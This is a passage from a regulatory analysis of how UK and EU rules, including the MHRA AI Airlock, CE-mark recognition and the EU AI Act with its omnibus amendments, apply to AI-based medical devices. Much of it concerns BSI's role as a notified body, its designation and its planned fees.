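The MHRA is testing some of these ideas in the AI Airlock, a supervised programme in which developers and regulators examine how the rules work for real AI products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The second phase lasted until March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Taking part does not replace a conformity assessment.

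One participant was Tortus, whose software listens to consultations and drafts notes. The MHRA does not regulate such a tool as a device if it only transcribes or summarises. The Airlock work on it concerned when the tool starts to influence clinical decisions, for example by suggesting diagnostic codes, and what should then trigger a new classification. Another participant, Eye2Gene, makes software that detects genetic eye disease. The MHRA used only simulation for that product and looked at how to plan its monitoring after sale.

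The MHRA found that products based on large language models may start to do things outside their intended purpose if they lack active safeguards. A device's class depends on that purpose, so a certificate, or a manufacturer's own Class I declaration, could stop matching the product without anyone deciding to change the product. The MHRA also found that users may check an AI system's output less carefully once they are used to it being right. An approved body that accepts human review as a safety measure therefore needs evidence that the review still works after months of use.

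The MHRA recommended guidance on planned changes, including limits on what a manufacturer may put in a plan for them. These conclusions are based on seven products and a series of workshops, so they are better evidence that problems exist than of how common those problems are.

UK approved bodies have representatives on the Airlock's committee of experts, and the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* lists approved bodies among the participants in a session on AI for in vitro diagnostics. Neither account names BSI, so they don't show whether it took part. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, on monitoring and planned changes, credits the MHRA, NICE, the NHS and unnamed partner organisations. It does not specifically mention approved bodies, though they would probably have to assess the plans.

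The third phase has government funding for three years from April 2026. The MHRA opened it to applicants on 6 October, with a focus on the monitoring of devices in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

### Foreign approvals or British scrutiny

Supporters of recognising CE marks argue that a second approval costs money and delays treatment without making devices safer. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said the decision would give patients uninterrupted access to the technologies they depend on. In Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026), Steve Lee of the trade association ABHI said companies choose where to invest partly based on whether they can avoid unnecessary duplication. Gerard Hanratty of the law firm Browne Jacobson said uncertainty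 about the rules had made it harder for many clients to plan and raise funds.

The consultation received 1,056 responses, of which 608 (58%) supported recognition for all the devices covered and 335 (32%) opposed it. But seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed broad recognition. EconoTimes reports that the objections concerned safety oversight and accountability if no British body reviews a device.

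The argument that a UK assessment would duplicate the EU one is strong where BSI does both. A BSI team in Milton Keynes would probably find little new in documentation that the Amsterdam team had already reviewed. The argument is weaker for products in Class I under EU law. Their CE mark rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, so Britain would have no independent EU approval to rely on.

The objection about accountability also has some merit. The MHRA can act against a device on the British market, but it does not supervise the BSI company in Amsterdam that approved the device.

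AI performance can vary with the hospital, its data and its staff, which is another reason for British scrutiny. This mainly justifies monitoring devices in Britain after sale, which the government would still require for CE-marked products. ABHI supports recognition, but told the MHRA in evidence that regulation has to continue after a product gets its mark, and that the agency needs more staff and expertise in AI.

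The recognition plan could also weaken the Commission's first reform. If Britain moved the app that makes unclear speech intelligible from Class I to Class IIa, but it stayed in Class I in the EU, a company using the UKCA route would need an approved body. A competitor could declare conformity under EU law, apply a CE mark and sell the same kind of app in Britain without using an approved body. In the consultation, 102 respondents preferred a narrower option that would have recognised only devices whose British class is the same as their EU class or lower. That option would have prevented this, but the government chose the broader one.

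## What the AI Act adds and where BSI stands

BSI's present AI review is based on the MDR's general rule about the state of the art. From 2 August 2028, most devices that contain AI and need a notified body will also have to comply with the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, which sets requirements for AI systems according to risk. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation known as the AI omnibus, postponed that date from 2 August 2027. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

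### When a device is high-risk

The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to high-risk AI systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is either the device itself or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. According to Doerge and Pérez Ruiz, devices in Class IIa and above need this assessment, as do sterile and measuring devices in Class I. The speech app for people with cerebral palsy is in Class I, so it is not high-risk under this rule. The version that ranks exercises for a therapist is high-risk because it is in Class IIa.

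Stand-alone software meets the first condition because it is itself the device. AI built into a larger device meets it if the AI is a "safety component", a term whose definition the omnibus revised. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

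A voice assistant in a Class IIb infusion pump isn't high-risk if it only helps nurses find pages in the manual, because that is a convenience. If it can also enter a dose, a misheard number could harm a patient, so the assistant becomes a safety component regardless of how the manufacturer describes it. One of BSI's examples, AI that monitors the hardware of a surgical robot, also remains high-risk under the new wording because its purpose is to keep the robot safe.

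### One assessment with more in it

Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer will follow the MDR procedure, and the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of it rather than in a second procedure. These requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The notified body will also assess the quality management system against the Act, but the manufacturer can add the new elements to its existing system.

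BSI's AI specialists already ask about most of these subjects. Under the AI Act, BSI will be able to cite a law written for AI, and will rely less on persuading manufacturers that its requests reflect the state of the art.

To limit duplication, the omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers can skip or reduce AI Act requirements because a sector law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission's guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due a day earlier. Manufacturers may therefore not know exactly what they have to do until a year before the deadline.

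The biggest change for BSI is its access to evidence. Where necessary, a notified body will be able to examine the training, validation and test datasets. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. According to Doerge and Pérez Ruiz, it could also see the source code if it needed to and other checks had not been sufficient. However, BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) mentions only documentation, datasets and models, so it is uncertain whether access extends to the code.

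For the CT software, BSI could run the model itself on scans from each make of scanner. How much this improves scrutiny depends on how often BSI decides its own tests are necessary.

The Act also has its own term, "substantial modification", for a change after release that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Later versions can therefore fall outside this definition if the retraining plan was part of the initial assessment.

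The definition doesn't distinguish retraining from a new network architecture, so a manufacturer could argue that it may plan for both. But BSI rejected planned architecture changes in the CT case under the device rules, which will continue to apply.

### The brain stimulator

In their 2025 webinar, Doerge and Pérez Ruiz applied the Act to a fictional company, Radiopic Limited. Its implant senses brain activity and responds with electrical stimulation to treat focal seizures. A machine-learning model that does not change after release controls the stimulation.

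The implant is in Class III because it is an active implantable device. Its model counts as AI under the Act because it infers from brain signals what stimulation to generate, without continuous human input. A system doesn't have to keep learning to count as AI. The model is also a safety component, since its failure could endanger the patient. The omnibus kept that part of the definition, so the implant is still high-risk.

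The dates given in the webinar are outdated. If Radiopic first sells the stimulator on or after 2 August 2028, the device must comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. If sales begin earlier, only the MDR applies until Radiopic makes a significant change to the design.

The omnibus makes clear that this exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold. If Radiopic lawfully sells one stimulator in July 2028, it can still sell identical ones in 2031 without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the webinar, a significant change of intended purpose also ends the exemption, but the amended article mentions only changes in design. It is therefore less clear whether the exemption would still apply if Radiopic offered the same implant for a different disease.

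The one exception, which the webinar's slides omit, is that providers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. In the case study, a Dutch hospital consortium implants the device. If the consortium counts as a public authority, Radiopic could lose its exemption on that date. The omnibus does not specify whether public hospitals are public authorities.

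The exemption rewards manufacturers for selling a product before August 2028 and then leaving its design unchanged. This is a poor incentive for AI because a model's performance can drift over time. The omnibus also doesn't specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

### BSI's recommendations and the adopted text

BSI published its position paper while the omnibus was still a proposal. The Commission's draft had removed the provisions on dataset testing for products such as medical devices. BSI objected that bias, gaps in the data and inappropriate use of data could then go undetected. The final text keeps those provisions, and the rest of it matches BSI's recommendations to varying degrees:

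| Subject | BSI's recommendation | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset testing | Restore the provisions the Commission had dropped | Includes them |
| Annex I | Leave every Section A law in Section A | Keeps medical devices there, but moves machinery to Section B |
| Start dates | Keep any delay short and do not tie it to technical standards | Sets 2 August 2028 for devices |
| Designation | Treat it as an extension of an existing designation | Allows a single application, but only where the sector law provides for one |
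| Deadline to apply | Give notified bodies flexibility | Keeps the 18-month limit |
| Work before designation | Clarify what notified bodies may do | Allows assessments on certain conditions |
| General-purpose AI | Give notified bodies a structured role | Requires the Commission to use them for some systems, but not for medical devices |

These matches do not show that BSI influenced the result, because other participants wanted some of the same things. The Council, for example, wanted to keep parallel requirements under the AI Act and the device regulations, according to MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association.

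BSI also has a commercial interest in several of its recommendations. Dataset testing and a role in checking general-purpose AI would create paid work for notified bodies, and a simpler designation would cut BSI's own costs. Its argument about undetected bias is still good, because a reviewer who sees only a description of the data has to trust whoever wrote it.

### Whether BSI may do this work

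An MDR designation does not make BSI a notified body under the AI Act. Under the omnibus, medical device notified bodies that want to assess high-risk AI must apply by 27 January 2028, 18 months after the omnibus's entry into force.

A notified body must use a new list of codes to specify in its application which AI systems it wants to assess. Some codes refer to the product law and others to the technology. For the CT software, BSI would need the code for medical devices and the one for machine learning that processes images and video. For a device based on a large language model, it would need the code for generative AI. Manufacturers will therefore have to check whether a body's designation covers their technology.

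Until then, device bodies may assess compliance with the AI Act only if their existing designation covered four of the Act's requirements for notified bodies. BSI describes these as independence, impartiality, integrity and competent personnel. It considers the first three similar to what the authorities already check, but argues that the authorities did not test competence in AI when they designated bodies under the MDR.

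If BSI is right, its MDR designation probably does not meet the condition, because BSI's Dutch company received it in 2019, almost five years before the AI Act entered into force. Unless a later reassessment covered AI, BSI would need a full AI Act designation before it could certify that a device meets the Act. It could continue its current AI reviews without one, because they are part of the MDR assessment.

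An authority could read the condition more generously and accept general competence in medical software. More bodies could then start early, but some might certify compliance with AI requirements without any authority having checked that they understood those requirements. BSI's objection is persuasive because it goes against BSI's short-term interest in starting early.

The interim power may also end too soon. A recital, part of the explanatory introduction to the omnibus, limits it to 18 months. On that reading, it would end in January 2028, about six months before the requirements for devices take effect. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but doesn't say that the power ends then. If BSI had applied on time but was still waiting for a decision in August 2028, it would be unclear whether it could assess a new AI device.

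BSI said in its October 2025 fee schedule that it was not yet operating as an AI notified body but was "working towards designation". This has probably not changed, since Team-NB expects that designation procedures may become possible only in early 2027, after the EU and its member states adopt further legislation.

In the Netherlands, the authority that handles MDR designations would also handle a combined application, unless the government chooses another. But BSI pointed out that the MDR does not provide for a combined application, so BSI may have to apply separately, although it can reuse documents from its MDR designation.

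### What BSI plans to charge

The 2025 schedule gives the following fees for work under the AI Act, before discounts:

| Item | Fee |
|---|---|
| Application, up to ten sites | €6,535, or €3,265 for an existing client |
| Quality system assessment | €2,390 per day |
| Documentation, datasets and models | €4,356 per day, at least three days |
| The same review with dedicated scheduling | €10,925 per day |
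| Annual management | €2,720 to €9,630, depending on support hours |

The technical review alone would therefore cost at least €13,068. Medium-sized companies get a discount of 10%, small ones 15% and micro-companies 20%.

If the maker of the exercise-ranking software is a small company and already a BSI client, its first full year would cost about €20,300 after the discount. This assumes two days of quality system assessment, three days of technical review and the cheapest annual support. BSI does not explain how it would combine these fees with its MDR charges. A combined assessment might cost less than the two sets of fees added together.

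### Too little time for notified bodies

Team-NB warns that the extra year will probably not be enough. If designation starts in early 2027, notified bodies will have about a year and a half to become designated and then assess devices. Delays to technical standards will also make those assessments more complex. Team-NB expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches and predicts a "failed implementation" for medical devices if current policies continue.

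Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but its timetable accounts realistically for the remaining steps. The exemption for devices already on sale should reduce the pressure, because unchanged products will not need a new assessment in August 2028. New and significantly redesigned devices would be the worst affected. Manufacturers may also rush to get MDR certificates before the deadline, which would put pressure on the same assessors.

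### Should medical devices leave Section A?

The rules could change again before they apply to devices. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products covered by Section A, which includes the MDR and IVDR. For products covered by Section B, its requirements take effect mostly through changes to the sector rules.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the device regulations would also amend this list, moving medical devices to Section B (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In the separate talks on the omnibus, Parliament's position of 26 March 2026 would have moved every Section A law to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The final omnibus moved only machinery and left the question of devices to the MDR reform. The law firm Taylor Wessing had expected that reform to become the main forum for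 resolving the overlap (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

Industry wants devices in Section B. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the MDR, its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a useful safety check. It makes the same argument about continuous glucose monitors, where the AI's risks can't be separated from the device's.

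This argument is weaker against the adopted text, which provides for one combined assessment. Industry can still reasonably complain that requirements overlap and that notified bodies must obtain a second designation. The Commission could use its power to limit duplicated requirements to reduce the overlap without moving devices to Section B, but notified bodies would still need the second designation.

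BSI wants to keep devices in Section A. It argues that moving them would reduce the role of notified bodies and common technical standards, and make AI requirements depend on later changes to each sector's rules, which could leave those requirements fragmented and uncertain. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, agrees, and in September 2026 it warned against using the MDR reform to take devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Like BSI, the companies it represents have a commercial interest in independent testing.

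Team-NB, by contrast, says the choice of section makes no difference to the requirements developers must meet, because under Section B legislators would have transferred them into the MDR and IVDR. That holds only if the transfer is complete and happens on time. For machinery, the omnibus requires the Commission to write equivalent rules that apply by 2 August 2028. A similar obligation for devices would answer much of BSI's objection. Without one, devices could for a time be subject to neither the AI Act's requirements nor equivalent ones in the MDR.

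Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its criticism suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B.

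The committee's vote does not change the law, because the full Parliament still has to vote and agree on a final text with the Council, which opposed the move in the omnibus talks. Until they agree, BSI has to prepare for a designation it may no longer need for medical devices, and manufacturers have to plan for 2 August 2028.
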